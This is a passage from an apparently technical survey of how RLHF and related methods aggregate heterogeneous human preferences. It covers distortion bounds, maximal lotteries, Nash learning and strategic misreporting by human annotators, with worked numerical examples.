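*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves a stronger result. When comparisons are anonymous, no method can reliably rank answers by average benefit better than chance if the number of comparisons it may use depends only on those averages. This holds for any continuous model of choice. One proof takes an arbitrary population, multiplies the strength of every preference by 100, and adds 99 indifferent people for each original person. The averages stay the same, but 99% of the labels are coin flips. A larger factor, with indifferent people added to match, brings the labels from any population as close to pure chance as one likes.

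In the same paper's example of how this affects a minority, 90% of users slightly prefer one answer, valuing it at 1 and the alternative at 0.5. The other 10% find the first answer offensive, valuing it at −10 and the alternative at 0.5. With a steepness of 1, the offensive answer wins 56% of comparisons, although its average value is −0.1 and the alternative's is 0.5.

Comparisons make it even harder to aim for something other than the average, such as the benefit of the worst-off group. They depend only on differences, so adding a constant to all of one person's values leaves that person's choices unchanged. Suppose Ann values y at 0.2 and y′ at 0.6, while Ben values them at 0.8 and 0.3. The worse-off person gets 0.2 under y and 0.3 under y′, so y′ is better by this standard. If we add 1 to both of Ann's values, the worse-off person gets 0.8 under y and 0.3 under y′, so y is now better,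 although neither person's comparisons have changed. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem. An objective like that of MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the lowest group's reward, therefore needs a common zero point that comparisons cannot supply.

### Distortion: how much benefit a rule can lose

A rule can't give an exact answer, but it might still come close. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how close using distortion, a quantity from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all possible populations, between the best achievable average benefit and the average benefit of what the rule selects. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the best possible average, while 4 means that people may get only a quarter of the average benefit they could have had.

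In their model, every benefit lies between 0 and 1, people choose with logistic noise of steepness η, and the developer has unlimited comparisons. A guarantee is possible because benefits are bounded. The impossibility proof of Shirali and colleagues relies on a few people having ever stronger preferences, and here the strength of a preference can't exceed 1.

If each person makes one comparison and the number of answers is large, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

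(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is roughly η/2 when η is large. The proof hides a valuable answer among worthless ones. Take η = 8 again, and let 3.8% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each answer except a, from which they get nothing. The small group picks a almost every time. The large group picks against it only slightly more often than not, and the two effects cancel, so a wins half its comparisons. All other pairs split evenly too. The data are coin flips throughout, and a rule can find a only by luck, though its average benefit is four times that of any other answer.

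For the Borda winner, which RLHF selects when nothing holds the model near its starting point, the guarantee is worse. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at least about η for large η and at most the square of the bound above, which is of order η². On the logistic curve, a preference of strength d raises the chance of picking the favoured answer above one half by between (σ(η) − ½)d and ηd/4. With η = 8, these limits are about d/2 and 2d, so a unit of benefit can count four times as much in one comparison as in another. The upper bound is squared because this factor can enter twice, once when the winner is scored against the other answers and once when the best answer is.

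| Steepness η | How often people pick an answer they favour by 1 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 4.0 | 16 |

Gölz and colleagues consider 4.6 a plausible steepness and call a worst-case distortion of 2.34 "quite reasonable". The figures also compare well with classical voting theory, in which voters never choose against their preferences and Borda's distortion is infinite.

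These ratios depend on where zero lies. In the example of the 60% and the 40%, if each person gets 0 from the answer they like less, the averages are 0.15 for y and 0.30 for y′, a ratio of 2. If each person gets 1 from the answer they like more, the averages are 0.70 and 0.85, a ratio of 1.21. The gaps between the answers and the comparisons are the same in both cases. The model also gives everyone the same steepness, so it treats a person with a mild but very consistent preference as someone who cares a great deal.

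### What changes when the model must stay near its starting point

RLHF does not normally move all the way to the Borda winner, because it penalises the chatbot for departing from its starting behaviour. Gölz and colleagues prove that this penalty can make the worst case far worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in η.

Their construction has three answers, a, b and c. In an example with η = 8, one person in 500 gets a benefit of 1 from b and nothing from a or c. Everyone else gets 1 from c, 0.125 from a and nothing from b. Most people like c best, but the starting model almost never produces it, and the penalty keeps it rare. In practice the choice is between a and b, which the starting model produces about equally often. The average benefit of a is 0.125 and that of b is 0.002.

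Now suppose the training comparisons involve c about 3,000 times as often as either a or b. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often they beat c. Both nearly always lose to c, but the tiny minority gives b a win rate of 0.23%, compared with 0.19% for a, so b gets the higher score. In a direct contest a would beat b 73% of the time, but such contests are too rare in the data to matter. The trained model gives b almost every time, and people get about one sixtieth of the benefit they could have had.

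The losers here are 99.8% of the population, so high distortion can arise when the scores reflect comparisons that are irrelevant to the choice the model has to make, and not only when a majority overrules a minority. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit, even for a fixed η, if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently.

The exponential result relies on training data that differ greatly from the starting model's own answers, which can happen when a developer trains on comparisons of another model's output. Gölz and colleagues left open how well RLHF performs when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the first paper, examines this mismatch and analyses RLHF with clipped (capped) rewards. Its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The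 exponential bound is therefore best read as a warning about mismatched data, not as an estimate of the loss RLHF usually causes.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

One method, the maximal lottery, reaches the best possible guarantee. It uses the pairwise shares directly instead of scores. The margin of y over z is the share who prefer y minus the share who prefer z. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the answers whose expected margin against any other set of probabilities is never negative. One always exists because it is an optimal strategy in a symmetric two-player game in which each player names an answer and the margin is the payoff.

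In Mishra's example of a cycle, the margins are 0.10 for X over Y, 0.50 for Y over Z and 0.40 for Z over X. The maximal lottery picks X with probability 0.5, Y with 0.4 and Z with 0.1. Someone who always played X against it would gain 0.10 whenever the lottery picked Y and lose 0.40 whenever it picked Z. The expected result is 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0, and it is also zero for always playing Y or always playing Z.

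Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to whole chatbots. The goal is a model whose answers people prefer at least half the time over any rival model's. Since nobody can list every possible answer, the developer approaches this equilibrium through self-play, training the model against opponents built from its earlier versions. The penalty for moving away from the starting model applies to both players.

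Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps distortion at about η/2 whatever the starting model, the strength of the penalty or the choice of comparison pairs. The equilibrium model wins at least half its comparisons against every model the penalty allows, including the one with the highest average benefit. A direct comparison converts between benefit and choice probability only once, so the factor of four (for η = 8) applies once instead of being squared as it is for Borda. In the example with three answers, Nash learning compares a with b directly and chooses a.

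The guarantee concerns the average, and a minority may gain nothing from it. The maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the profile of 100 voters, it picks A, which 49 people rank last, whereas the Borda count picks B. In the example of the 60% and the 40%, the lottery picks y, which is worse on average. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a ratio of up to 4, because the ratio here is 2.

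The probabilities in a cycle also don't follow the size of the groups. In the cycle above, X, Y and Z are the first choices of 30%, 45% and 25% of people, but the lottery picks them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which fits Nash learning to a fixed log of comparisons, notes that the resulting model "serves this same lottery to every user". Someone who finds Z intolerable therefore gets it as often as someone who loves it. Exact copies of an answer don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, however close they are.

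### How optimisation enlarges a majority

Training at a high tilt strength exaggerates a majority, as the earlier split of 51 to 49 showed, and a clearer majority grows much faster. If 60% of annotators prefer y to y′, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and an even start leads to

odds of y after training = (0.6 / 0.4)^β,

where β is again the tilt strength. At β = 2 the chatbot gives y 69% of the time, at 5 88%, and at 10 98%. The annotators' disagreement is still in the reward, as a small gap, but it has almost vanished from the chatbot's behaviour. A starting model that leans the other way gives the minority little protection. If it gives y′ 90% of the time, training at a tilt strength of 10 still brings y up to 87%.

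This can do harm when the more popular answer is worse on average, as in the example where y wins 53% of comparisons. If people get nothing from the answer they like less, a starting model that gives both answers equally often provides an average benefit of 0.225. Training it on people's preferences at a tilt strength of 10 makes it give y 76% of the time and lowers the average benefit to about 0.185.

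Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse, a term they take from Xiao and colleagues. Strong optimisation concentrates the chatbot's probability on a few high-reward answers even when the reward would support a wider range, so the chatbot expresses majority views more often and its answers vary less. Nash learning has the same problem. With the same 60 to 40 split, a chatbot that starts out giving both answers equally often, and a penalty weight of 1/10, its equilibrium gives y 73% of the time. With a weight of 1/100, it gives y almost always.

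One remedy is to replace the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a reward for spreading probability widely. If this reward has a weight of 1, the optimal chatbot gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(r). For two answers, this reproduces the 60 to 40 split exactly. Xiao and colleagues proposed a "matching" regularisation with this aim. With three or more answers, however, the result depends on how well the scores represent the voters' preferences. In the profile of 100 voters, the fitted scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. The chatbot would therefore give B 58% of the time, A 29% and C 13%, although 51 voters rank A first and none rank C first.

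An earlier paper, which shares four authors with the survey, suggested another approach. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed share on every pair, and uses each model to guide a separate chatbot. Picking one of these chatbots at random for each conversation would preserve the disagreement, but it would not recover how strongly anyone held a preference, because the shares don't contain that information.

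### What a second comparison per person reveals

Asking each person the same question twice shows whether a nearly even result comes from firm disagreement or general indifference, which no number of single answers can show. In both of the populations described earlier, y wins 53% of comparisons. People in the first are split between a mild preference for y and a strong one for y′, while everyone in the second favours y very slightly. If each person judged the pair twice, with independent noise each time, 47% of the first population would pick y both times, compared with 28% of the second.

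Developers can ask each person different questions rather than repeat one that the person would remember. Suppose the public is evenly divided over either length or formality, and the developer does not know which. Each person compares a long formal answer with a short informal one, then a long informal answer with a short formal one. The votes on each pair split evenly in either case. But each person picks the longer answer both times or neither time if the disagreement is about length, and exactly once if it is about formality.

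Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, turn this into theorems. As in the work on linear rewards, a voter's benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Voters choose without error, and the developer can find a pair of answers that differ in any desired direction of feature space. Under these assumptions,

- one comparison per voter is enough to find the answer with the highest average benefit,
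- one comparison per voter cannot reveal how unequally the benefit is spread, and
- two comparisons per voter determine the entire distribution of voters' weights.

The first result is consistent with the impossibility proofs above because it also assumes that every voter's list of weights has length 1, so everyone has the same total amount of preference to distribute over the features. The proof by Shirali and colleagues relies on some people caring 100 times as much as they did before and others not caring at all, and this assumption rules out both. One can then estimate the average weights by asking each voter about a random direction, recording the direction of the answer they chose, and taking the mean over all voters. For any single voter, the recorded directions average out to a fixed multiple of that voter's weights, so the mean over the population points along the average weights.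 The theorem is useful if one is willing to give every person equal total strength, which is as much an ethical decision as a statistical one.

The third result is surprising because one might expect finer details of the distribution to require ever more answers per person. Developers who know the distribution can pursue aims other than a high average. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer benefits everyone by 2, while another benefits half the people by 3 and the other half by 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who scores each answer by its average minus some multiple of the standard deviation would choose the first, and needs to know the spread to do so. Ge and colleagues also use the distribution to select a set of answers so that each person likes at least one.

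Other kinds of feedback can replace a second comparison. Ge and colleagues show that one response per voter is enough to identify the distribution if voters respond only when their preference is strong. Halpern and colleagues report similar results for asking people to pick the best of three answers, and add that the time a person takes to choose can also indicate how strong their preference is. The easiest step is to record who gave which label. Ge and colleagues observe that developers typically build preference datasets without annotator identifiers. InstructGPT's small team of contractors produced many judgments linked by annotator, but reward training did not use the links.

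Linking each person's comparisons helps only if the aggregation rule can use the extra information. Gölz and colleagues extend their lower bound of about η/2 to any number of comparisons per person, for every rule that almost never chooses an answer that loses to each of the others by a majority. Borda and maximal lotteries are both such rules. To do better, a rule must sometimes choose an answer that loses every majority contest, because a minority wants it strongly enough. Many people would find such a rule hard to accept, and it would reward voters who exaggerate.

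*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves that comparisons of single decisions can completely miss a preference about the overall pattern of decisions. The paper considers a task in which an AI system gives items, one at a time, to one of two recipients. A person may want the items spread evenly between the two, but this gives no reason to prefer either recipient for any single item.

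### The limits of training one model directly on mixed preferences

Shirali and colleagues examine what a developer can achieve by using linked labels and a direct method such as DPO to train one chatbot for everyone.

DPO by itself follows the Borda order, and Shirali and colleagues show how this can favour an answer that few people care for. In their example, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but the medium summary comes first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either rival. The order also depends on which answers the developer compares most often. Using 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, they estimated how much each political group valued the options and varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. The Borda order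 changed for 306 questions, and the winner changed for 136.

Two labels per person are enough to improve DPO. Standard DPO treats the population as one person with average preferences. The corrected version also estimates how much preferences vary, using the correlation between the same person's answers, and adjusts the predicted share of people who prefer an answer for the curvature of the logistic function. The correction is approximate and works best when people's preferences are not too far apart. In a small simulation with three types of user, DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average value. Making the correction twice as strong as the theory prescribes worked even better.

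An exact method needs much more data, namely a label from every type of user on every pair. Shirali and colleagues then keep only the pairs on which all types agree, which lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority with mild ones. For example, suppose there are five types of equal size with a steepness of 8, and three favour y by 0.25 while two favour y′ by 0.75. All five pick y only if both types with strong preferences choose against them, which almost never happens. It is far more likely that the three types with mild preferences choose against theirs and make the vote unanimous for y′. Unanimous votes therefore favour y′ by about 400 to 1. In general, the odds of unanimity for one answer rather than the other depend only on the sum of everyone's preferences, which is the quantity the developer wants to know.

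In this example all five types agree in only about one round in 600, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types of user and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, every direct loss that leads to the right chatbot must discard all the cases of disagreement. The theorem covers losses that depend on a prompt and its answers only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models assign to the answers, as DPO's loss does.

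They also tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on a public dataset. They relabelled the data using three invented user types, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. To get enough data, they redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed, which would be impractical with real annotators. The trained chatbot's implied ranking matched the true average preference on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. For separate reward models, the figures were 93.9% with the unanimity method and 89.6% without it.

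As a practical alternative to direct training, Shirali and colleagues recommend fitting one reward model for each type of user, averaging the models' scores, relabeling the comparisons with that average, and training the chatbot on the new labels. This uses all the data, including the disagreements, but the developer must be able to tell the types apart and pay to train and store a model for each.

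## Theorems on strategic voting by those who give feedback

The theorems so far assume that people report their real preferences, apart from random error. Someone who cares how the system will behave may get a result they prefer by answering falsely. In the profile of 100 voters (51 for A over B over C, 49 for B over C over A), B wins the Borda count with 149 points to A's 102. Suppose 48 of the 51 who like A best falsely rank B last. A keeps its 102 points, B drops to 101, C rises to 97, and A wins.

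In reward training, these 48 people would only have to lie when comparing B and C, by saying that C is better. The fitted scores follow the Borda order, so A comes out on top, but it leads B by only about 0.013, whereas B led A by 0.71 when everyone was honest. At a tilt strength of 10, the chatbot now gives A 42% of the time, B 37% and C 21%. With honest answers it gave B almost every time. The 48 get their favourite far more often, but they also sometimes get C, which they like least.

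If six of the 49 respond by ranking C above B, C reaches 103 points and wins. All 49 prefer C to A, but nobody likes C best.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the other voters do. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved how few such rules there are. Their theorem covers any rule that takes one ranking from each voter and returns a single winner. Suppose that

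- voters may rank the options in any order,
- at least three options can win, and
- the rule is strategyproof.

Then the rule is a dictatorship: the winner is always one particular voter's favourite among the options that can win.

The theorem concerns a lone voter. In the example, once 47 people have ranked B last, A and B are tied at 102 points and the 48th can decide the winner alone. Every rule that meets the first two conditions and is not a dictatorship has some profile in which a single voter can gain by voting strategically. The theorem does not show how common those profiles are, and the profile in which B leads by 149 to 102 is not one of them.

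Better rules are possible if one of the conditions is dropped. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote for an option can never hurt it. Strategyproof rules can also exist when preferences are restricted. Suppose everyone has an ideal length for an answer and likes other lengths less the further they are from it. The developer can then ask for everyone's ideal and take the median. Someone whose ideal is above the median can't raise it by naming a higher number, and naming a number below the median can only move it further from their ideal.

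Picking the winner partly at random helps less. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ballot or chooses between two fixed options. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses this theorem in its proofs.

### Two groups and an averaged preference

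Noothigattu and colleagues' system for driverless cars averages the voters' lists of weights. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies this averaging in a model with two groups. The minority group is a share α < 1/2 of the population, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Because only the direction of a list of weights affects which option scores higher, the model treats each list as a vector of length 1. It assumes that people report their vectors directly and that the difference between two options' features is equally likely to point in any direction.

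If M is the majority's arrow and m the minority's, the system acts on the direction of

c = (1 − α) M + α m.

Two arrows φ degrees apart disagree on a fraction φ/180 of all decisions, so each group wants c to point as close to its own arrow as possible. When both groups are honest, c lies between M and m, and the minority wins the disputes in which c disagrees with M. Its share of disputes is therefore ψ/φ, where φ is the angle between M and m, and ψ is the angle between M and c, given by

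tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

When a 30% minority's arrow is 60 degrees from the majority's, ψ is 17 degrees, or about 28% of the 60. The table gives the shares calculated from the model for three minority sizes.

| Angle between the groups | Decisions in dispute | Disputes won by a 10% minority | By a 30% minority | By a 45% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 9% | 28% | 44% |
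| 90° | 50% | 7% | 26% | 44% |
| 150° | 83% | 2% | 13% | 36% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. When the two groups' arrows are 150 degrees apart, the minority's points mostly opposite to the majority's, so it shortens the combined arrow but hardly turns it, and the length has no effect on decisions.

Feffer and colleagues then let each group report any arrow of length 1, truthful or not. The majority can always make c point exactly along M. The minority contributes an arrow of length α and the majority a longer one, of length 1 − α. Because the majority's arrow is longer, it can tilt far enough to cancel any sideways push from the minority and still leave c pointing forwards along M.

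A pair of reports is a pure equilibrium if neither group picks its report at random and neither could do better by changing only its own report. In any pure equilibrium the majority wins every dispute, because if it were losing any, it could do better by switching to the report that makes c point along M.

In the equilibrium with a 30% minority, the minority reports an arrow at right angles to M, on its own side, and the majority reports an arrow about 25.4 degrees to the other side of M. The sideways pushes are 0.3 and 0.7 × sin 25.4° = 0.3, so they cancel. The minority cannot improve on this, because its report already turns c 25.4 degrees away from the majority's report, which is the most that any minority report can do.

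No pure equilibrium exists if the groups' arrows are nearly opposed, meaning at least about 155 degrees apart for a 30% minority or about 125 degrees for a 45% minority. The minority can then bring c closer to its own arrow by pulling it round the other side of the circle. The majority's best reply is to lean the other way, which makes the minority switch again, so the reports never settle.

A minority gains from exaggerating its preferences only while the majority reports honestly. At 60 degrees, a 30% minority can raise the share of disputes it wins from 28% to 42% by reporting a more extreme arrow, but that share falls to zero once the majority responds.

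Real groups are less uniform than this, and visitors to Moral Machine answered dilemmas instead of reporting weights. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group need not collude, because they all want the same result. Members who share a goal have no reason to abandon a strategy that works for the group. But because one person barely changes an average over 1.3 million people, they also have little incentive to look for such a strategy.

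### How much one annotator can distort

Small teams of annotators are different because each person has more influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues model k annotators who each label n comparisons. An annotator's benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. An annotator misreports by answering as someone with different weights would.

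An annotator can gain by misreporting preferences to a method that estimates each annotator's weights on an answer's features and picks the answer with the highest total benefit. Suppose there are two features, and one annotator cares only about the first and the other only about the second, each with a weight of 1. Answer a has the features (0.5, 0.5) and answer b has (0.75, 0). The totals are 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the method picks a, which gives the first annotator a benefit of 0.5. If that annotator pretends to dislike the second feature, with weights of (1, −1), the apparent total for a drops to 0.5. The method then picks b, and the first annotator gets 0.75. An annotator can also use the same false weights to manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the lowest reward.

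Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one dishonest annotator can destroy almost all of the benefit. In a version of their construction with invented features, a hundred annotators each give clarity a weight of 0.01, and one more cares only about mentions of a certain product, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about formality. Answer a scores 0.99 on clarity. Answer b scores 0.01 on product mentions and almost 1 on formality. The true totals are 0.99 for a and 0.01 for b. But if the last annotator consistently chooses as though they cared only about formality, with a weight of 1, b's apparent total rises to almost 1 and beats a's 0.99. The dishonest annotator gains 0.01, while the others lose 0.99 in total.

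The example needs the hundred honest annotators to have preferences so weak that together they add up to no more than one person is allowed to claim. If each of them gave clarity a weight of 1, the true total for a would be 99 and the lie would fail. The theorem is therefore most worrying for questions that most annotators hardly care about. It also gives developers a reason to limit how large one annotator's estimated weights can be.

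### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method must in some cases deliver only 1/k of the achievable benefit, where k is the number of annotators (1% with 100 annotators).

The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. If every answer has its own feature, annotators can rank the answers in any order, so a strategyproof method must either always pick one annotator's favorite answer, making that annotator a dictator, or choose between two fixed answers. Suppose the dictator values one answer at 1 and a second at slightly less, while everyone else values the second at 1 and the first at almost nothing. With k annotators, the dictator's choice produces a total benefit of about 1, while the second answer would have produced almost k. A method limited to two fixed answers does badly when every annotator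 finds both nearly worthless.

Choosing the dictator at random does not solve the problem. Suppose every annotator has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice. Each values it almost as much as their favourite and values everything else very little. The second choice would give every annotator nearly everything they want, but a random dictator never picks it.

Like the distortion bounds, this result describes the worst case over all possible preferences. Better methods, such as taking the median of ideal lengths, are possible when preferences and answers can vary only in restricted ways.

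### The median of estimates

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose extends the median to many features. It has four steps:

1. Fit a list of weights to each annotator's comparisons separately.
2. Draw a margin of error around each list, which shrinks as the annotator labels more comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights, and do this for every combination of weights within the margins.
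4. Judge each possible chatbot by the worst of these medians, and pick the one that scores best.

A median is hard to move by exaggeration. Suppose five annotators give a feature weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the first annotator reports −10, the mean falls to −1, which reverses the system's behaviour, but the median is still 1.

The proof also makes the strong assumption that the developer can raise or lower each feature of the chatbot's behaviour independently. The best chatbot then has each feature at its maximum if the annotators' median weight on it is positive, and at its minimum if the median is negative. The median is positive when most annotators have positive weights, so with unlimited data the method amounts to a majority vote between two options on each feature, which is strategyproof. In real text, however, features are tied together. A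 more detailed answer is usually longer, for example, so the developer cannot adjust detail and length separately.

With limited data the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can flip the sign of a median. An annotator's gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per annotator, so quadrupling n halves the bound. The annotator's comparisons must also cover every kind of behaviour that a lie might bring about, not only the behaviour that is best for the group.

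Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss of average benefit, in order of magnitude, by

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n).

Because of the second term, if the number of annotators doubles, each must give four times as many labels to keep the loss from rising. The first term measures the gap between the median and the mean, which they argue vanishes as the number of annotators grows. This holds if the weights are spread evenly around the mean, but not if the weights are skewed. In the earlier population, where 60% favour y by 0.25 and 40% favour y′ by 0.75, the median preference is 0.25 in favour of y and the mean is 0.15 in favour of y′, and adding annotators would not close that gap.

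The median doesn't protect a minority either. Feffer and colleagues note that in the two-group model, the majority wins every dispute under a feature-by-feature median, even when everyone is honest.

### Charging annotators for their influence

Another approach keeps the aggregation rule but penalizes lying. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators state how likely each answer is to be the better one instead of picking one, and the developer pools these estimates.

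Under one pooling rule, a single annotator can overrule any number of others. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one annotator gives the first of two answers 60%, and all the others give it 20%. The lowest figures are 20% for the first answer and 40% for the second, so the pooled opinion gives the first one third. If the lone annotator claims to give it 87%, the lowest figure for the second answer falls to 13%, and the pooled opinion gives the first answer about 60%, which is that annotator's true opinion. With 100 annotators, the same lie would shift an ordinary average by less than 0.3 percentage points.

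Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory. The pooled opinion is the one with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Each annotator pays a charge equal to the extra distance their report imposes on the others. The annotator's total loss is their own distance from the result plus everyone else's distance, minus an amount they cannot affect. Since the rule minimises the sum of those distances, the annotator does best by reporting truthfully.

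Suppose distance is the squared difference, so that the pooled opinion is the average. Two annotators score an answer 0.2 and a third scores it 0.8, for an average of 0.4. If the third annotator reports 1 instead, the average moves to 0.47. This reduces the annotator's loss by 0.049 but raises their charge by 0.062, so lying leaves them worse off.

If everyone reports honestly, the dissenter in this example pays 0.08 and the others pay 0.02 each. People with unusual views pay more because they move the result more. The design also assumes a known rate at which annotators trade money for a result closer to their own opinion. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charges as a tax, or that developers could deduct them from annotators' pay, but acknowledge that most RLHF systems have no such arrangement.

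### Reweighting annotators by their accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoid payments by changing how much each annotator counts. Training proceeds in rounds. In every round the annotators state the probability that one answer is better than another, and the developer averages these figures using the current weights. The developer then releases the model and observes which answers customers prefer. Each annotator's weight for the next round is

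new weight = old weight × (1 − a × average squared error),

where the error is the difference between the annotator's stated probability and the customers' choice, recorded as 1 or 0, and a is a small step size.

A squared-error penalty gives annotators a reason to report honestly. If an annotator believes that the chance is q and reports r, the expected penalty is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when r = q. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting maximises an annotator's expected weight over time, and that the system's average error approaches that of the best single annotator. A plain average does not achieve this, because it gives every annotator the same weight regardless of accuracy. A median also fails. In their model, annotators want the system to select their own report, so they converge on a common figure that need not be what anyone believes. Their simulations support these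 claims, but use randomly generated preferences and customer choices.

The method treats disagreement as inaccuracy. Suppose customers split 70 to 30 on every comparison. An annotator who reports 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and one who shares the minority's taste and reports 0.3 has an expected penalty of 0.37. With the step size that Hao and Duan recommend for five annotators and 100 rounds (about 0.12), the second annotator ends up with roughly a seventh of the first one's weight. An annotator who knows that customers have different tastes does best by reporting a prediction of those tastes rather than their own. The incentive also disappears in the last round, when there is no future weight to protect.

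### Voting question by question, and random dictatorship

If most people prefer one answer on each question, a strategyproof system could hold a separate vote on every question. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach for a system that will face many questions, each with two possible answers. Each person's benefit is again a weighted sum of features, and it adds up across questions.

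In their scheme, people report their weights, and the developer uses them only to work out which answer each person would choose on each question. A separate vote then settles each question, using any rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely and a unanimous choice always wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that all such schemes are strategyproof. A false report can only change a person's votes, and a changed vote can only make their preferred answer on that question less likely. Because a person's benefits add up across questions, these changes cannot leave them better off overall. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that people's preferences over whole systems can take any form, and they cannot when benefits add up in this way.

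Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe strategyproofness in terms of a menu. The other participants' reports determine a menu of possible systems, and the rule gives the remaining participant their favourite from it. This person's own report can't change the menu, so lying can't get them a system they like more.

These guarantees cover only a person acting alone. Suppose three people vote on three questions, and each strongly wants a yes on a different question and mildly wants a no on the other two. If they vote honestly, the majority answer to every question is no. But two of them can agree to vote yes on each other's questions, and both will prefer the result.

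Under random dictatorship, the developer picks a participant at random for each question and follows that person's choice. In the two-group model, a 30% minority would win 30% of disputes at any angle. Feffer and colleagues say the method is both proportional and strategyproof, but they cite the old objection that it leaves too much to chance. They suggest that the ethics of driverless cars may be too important to decide this way. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the developer does not need to draw lots. A single model with random responses can give every participant the same expected benefit as the lottery, exactly or to any desired accuracy, although its answers to particular questions may differ from the lottery's.

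Random dictatorship has no worst-case guarantee on average benefit, because its result does not depend on how strongly people feel. In the population split 60% to 40%, it gives y 60% of the time, although y is worse on average, so it does slightly worse than a coin flip. A majority vote does worse still, since it always gives y. Losses can grow without limit only when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak one in the opposite direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in the four sets of real preferences they examined.

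### When ordinary RLHF is open to exaggeration

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, with anonymous comparisons, resembles random dictatorship. If the finished model faces the same mix of two-answer questions as the annotators did, everyone's expected benefit is the same as if the system picked a random annotator for each question and copied their response. RLHF is therefore strategyproof when annotators always choose the answer they prefer.

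The theorem is consistent with the example of the 48 voters who helped A by lying about B and C, because the developer uses the scores differently in each. If the model chooses between two given answers at the rates that the scores imply, the lie raises its rate of choosing A over B from 33% to 50% but lowers its rate of choosing A over C from 69% to 52%. These changes cancel out for A, but the model also chooses B over C only 51% of the time instead of 82%, so the liars lose overall. The theorem does not cover a developer who trains a chatbot hard towards the single highest-scoring answer. That developer relies only on the order of the scores, so the lie can benefit the liars.

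RLHF also stops being strategyproof when choices are noisy. An annotator with a mild preference might pick the favoured answer 88% of the time. Picking it every time makes the preference look stronger and moves the model further in the annotator's direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every annotator with some influence gains by exaggerating, whatever the others do, and gains more by exaggerating more. If everyone did this, the comparisons would lose the little information that noise provides about how strong each preference is.

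An annotator who exaggerates by increasing the weights behind their choices is hard to call dishonest, because a careful annotator who made fewer mistakes would give exactly the same labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting as a change in these weights, partly to distinguish manipulation from the correction of errors, but the definition does not separate the two in this case.

### Do annotators know or care enough to lie?

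One objection is that paid annotators do not know the aggregation rule and do not care which model comes out of training. How much this matters depends on the theorem.

| Result | What a participant must know | Must they care how the system behaves? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 voters rank B last | The rule, the rival to beat, and that enough others will join in | Yes |
| The majority cancels the minority's report (Feffer and colleagues) | The direction of the average and the sizes of the groups | Yes |
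| One annotator outweighs a hundred (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Which features the answers have and roughly what others want | Yes |
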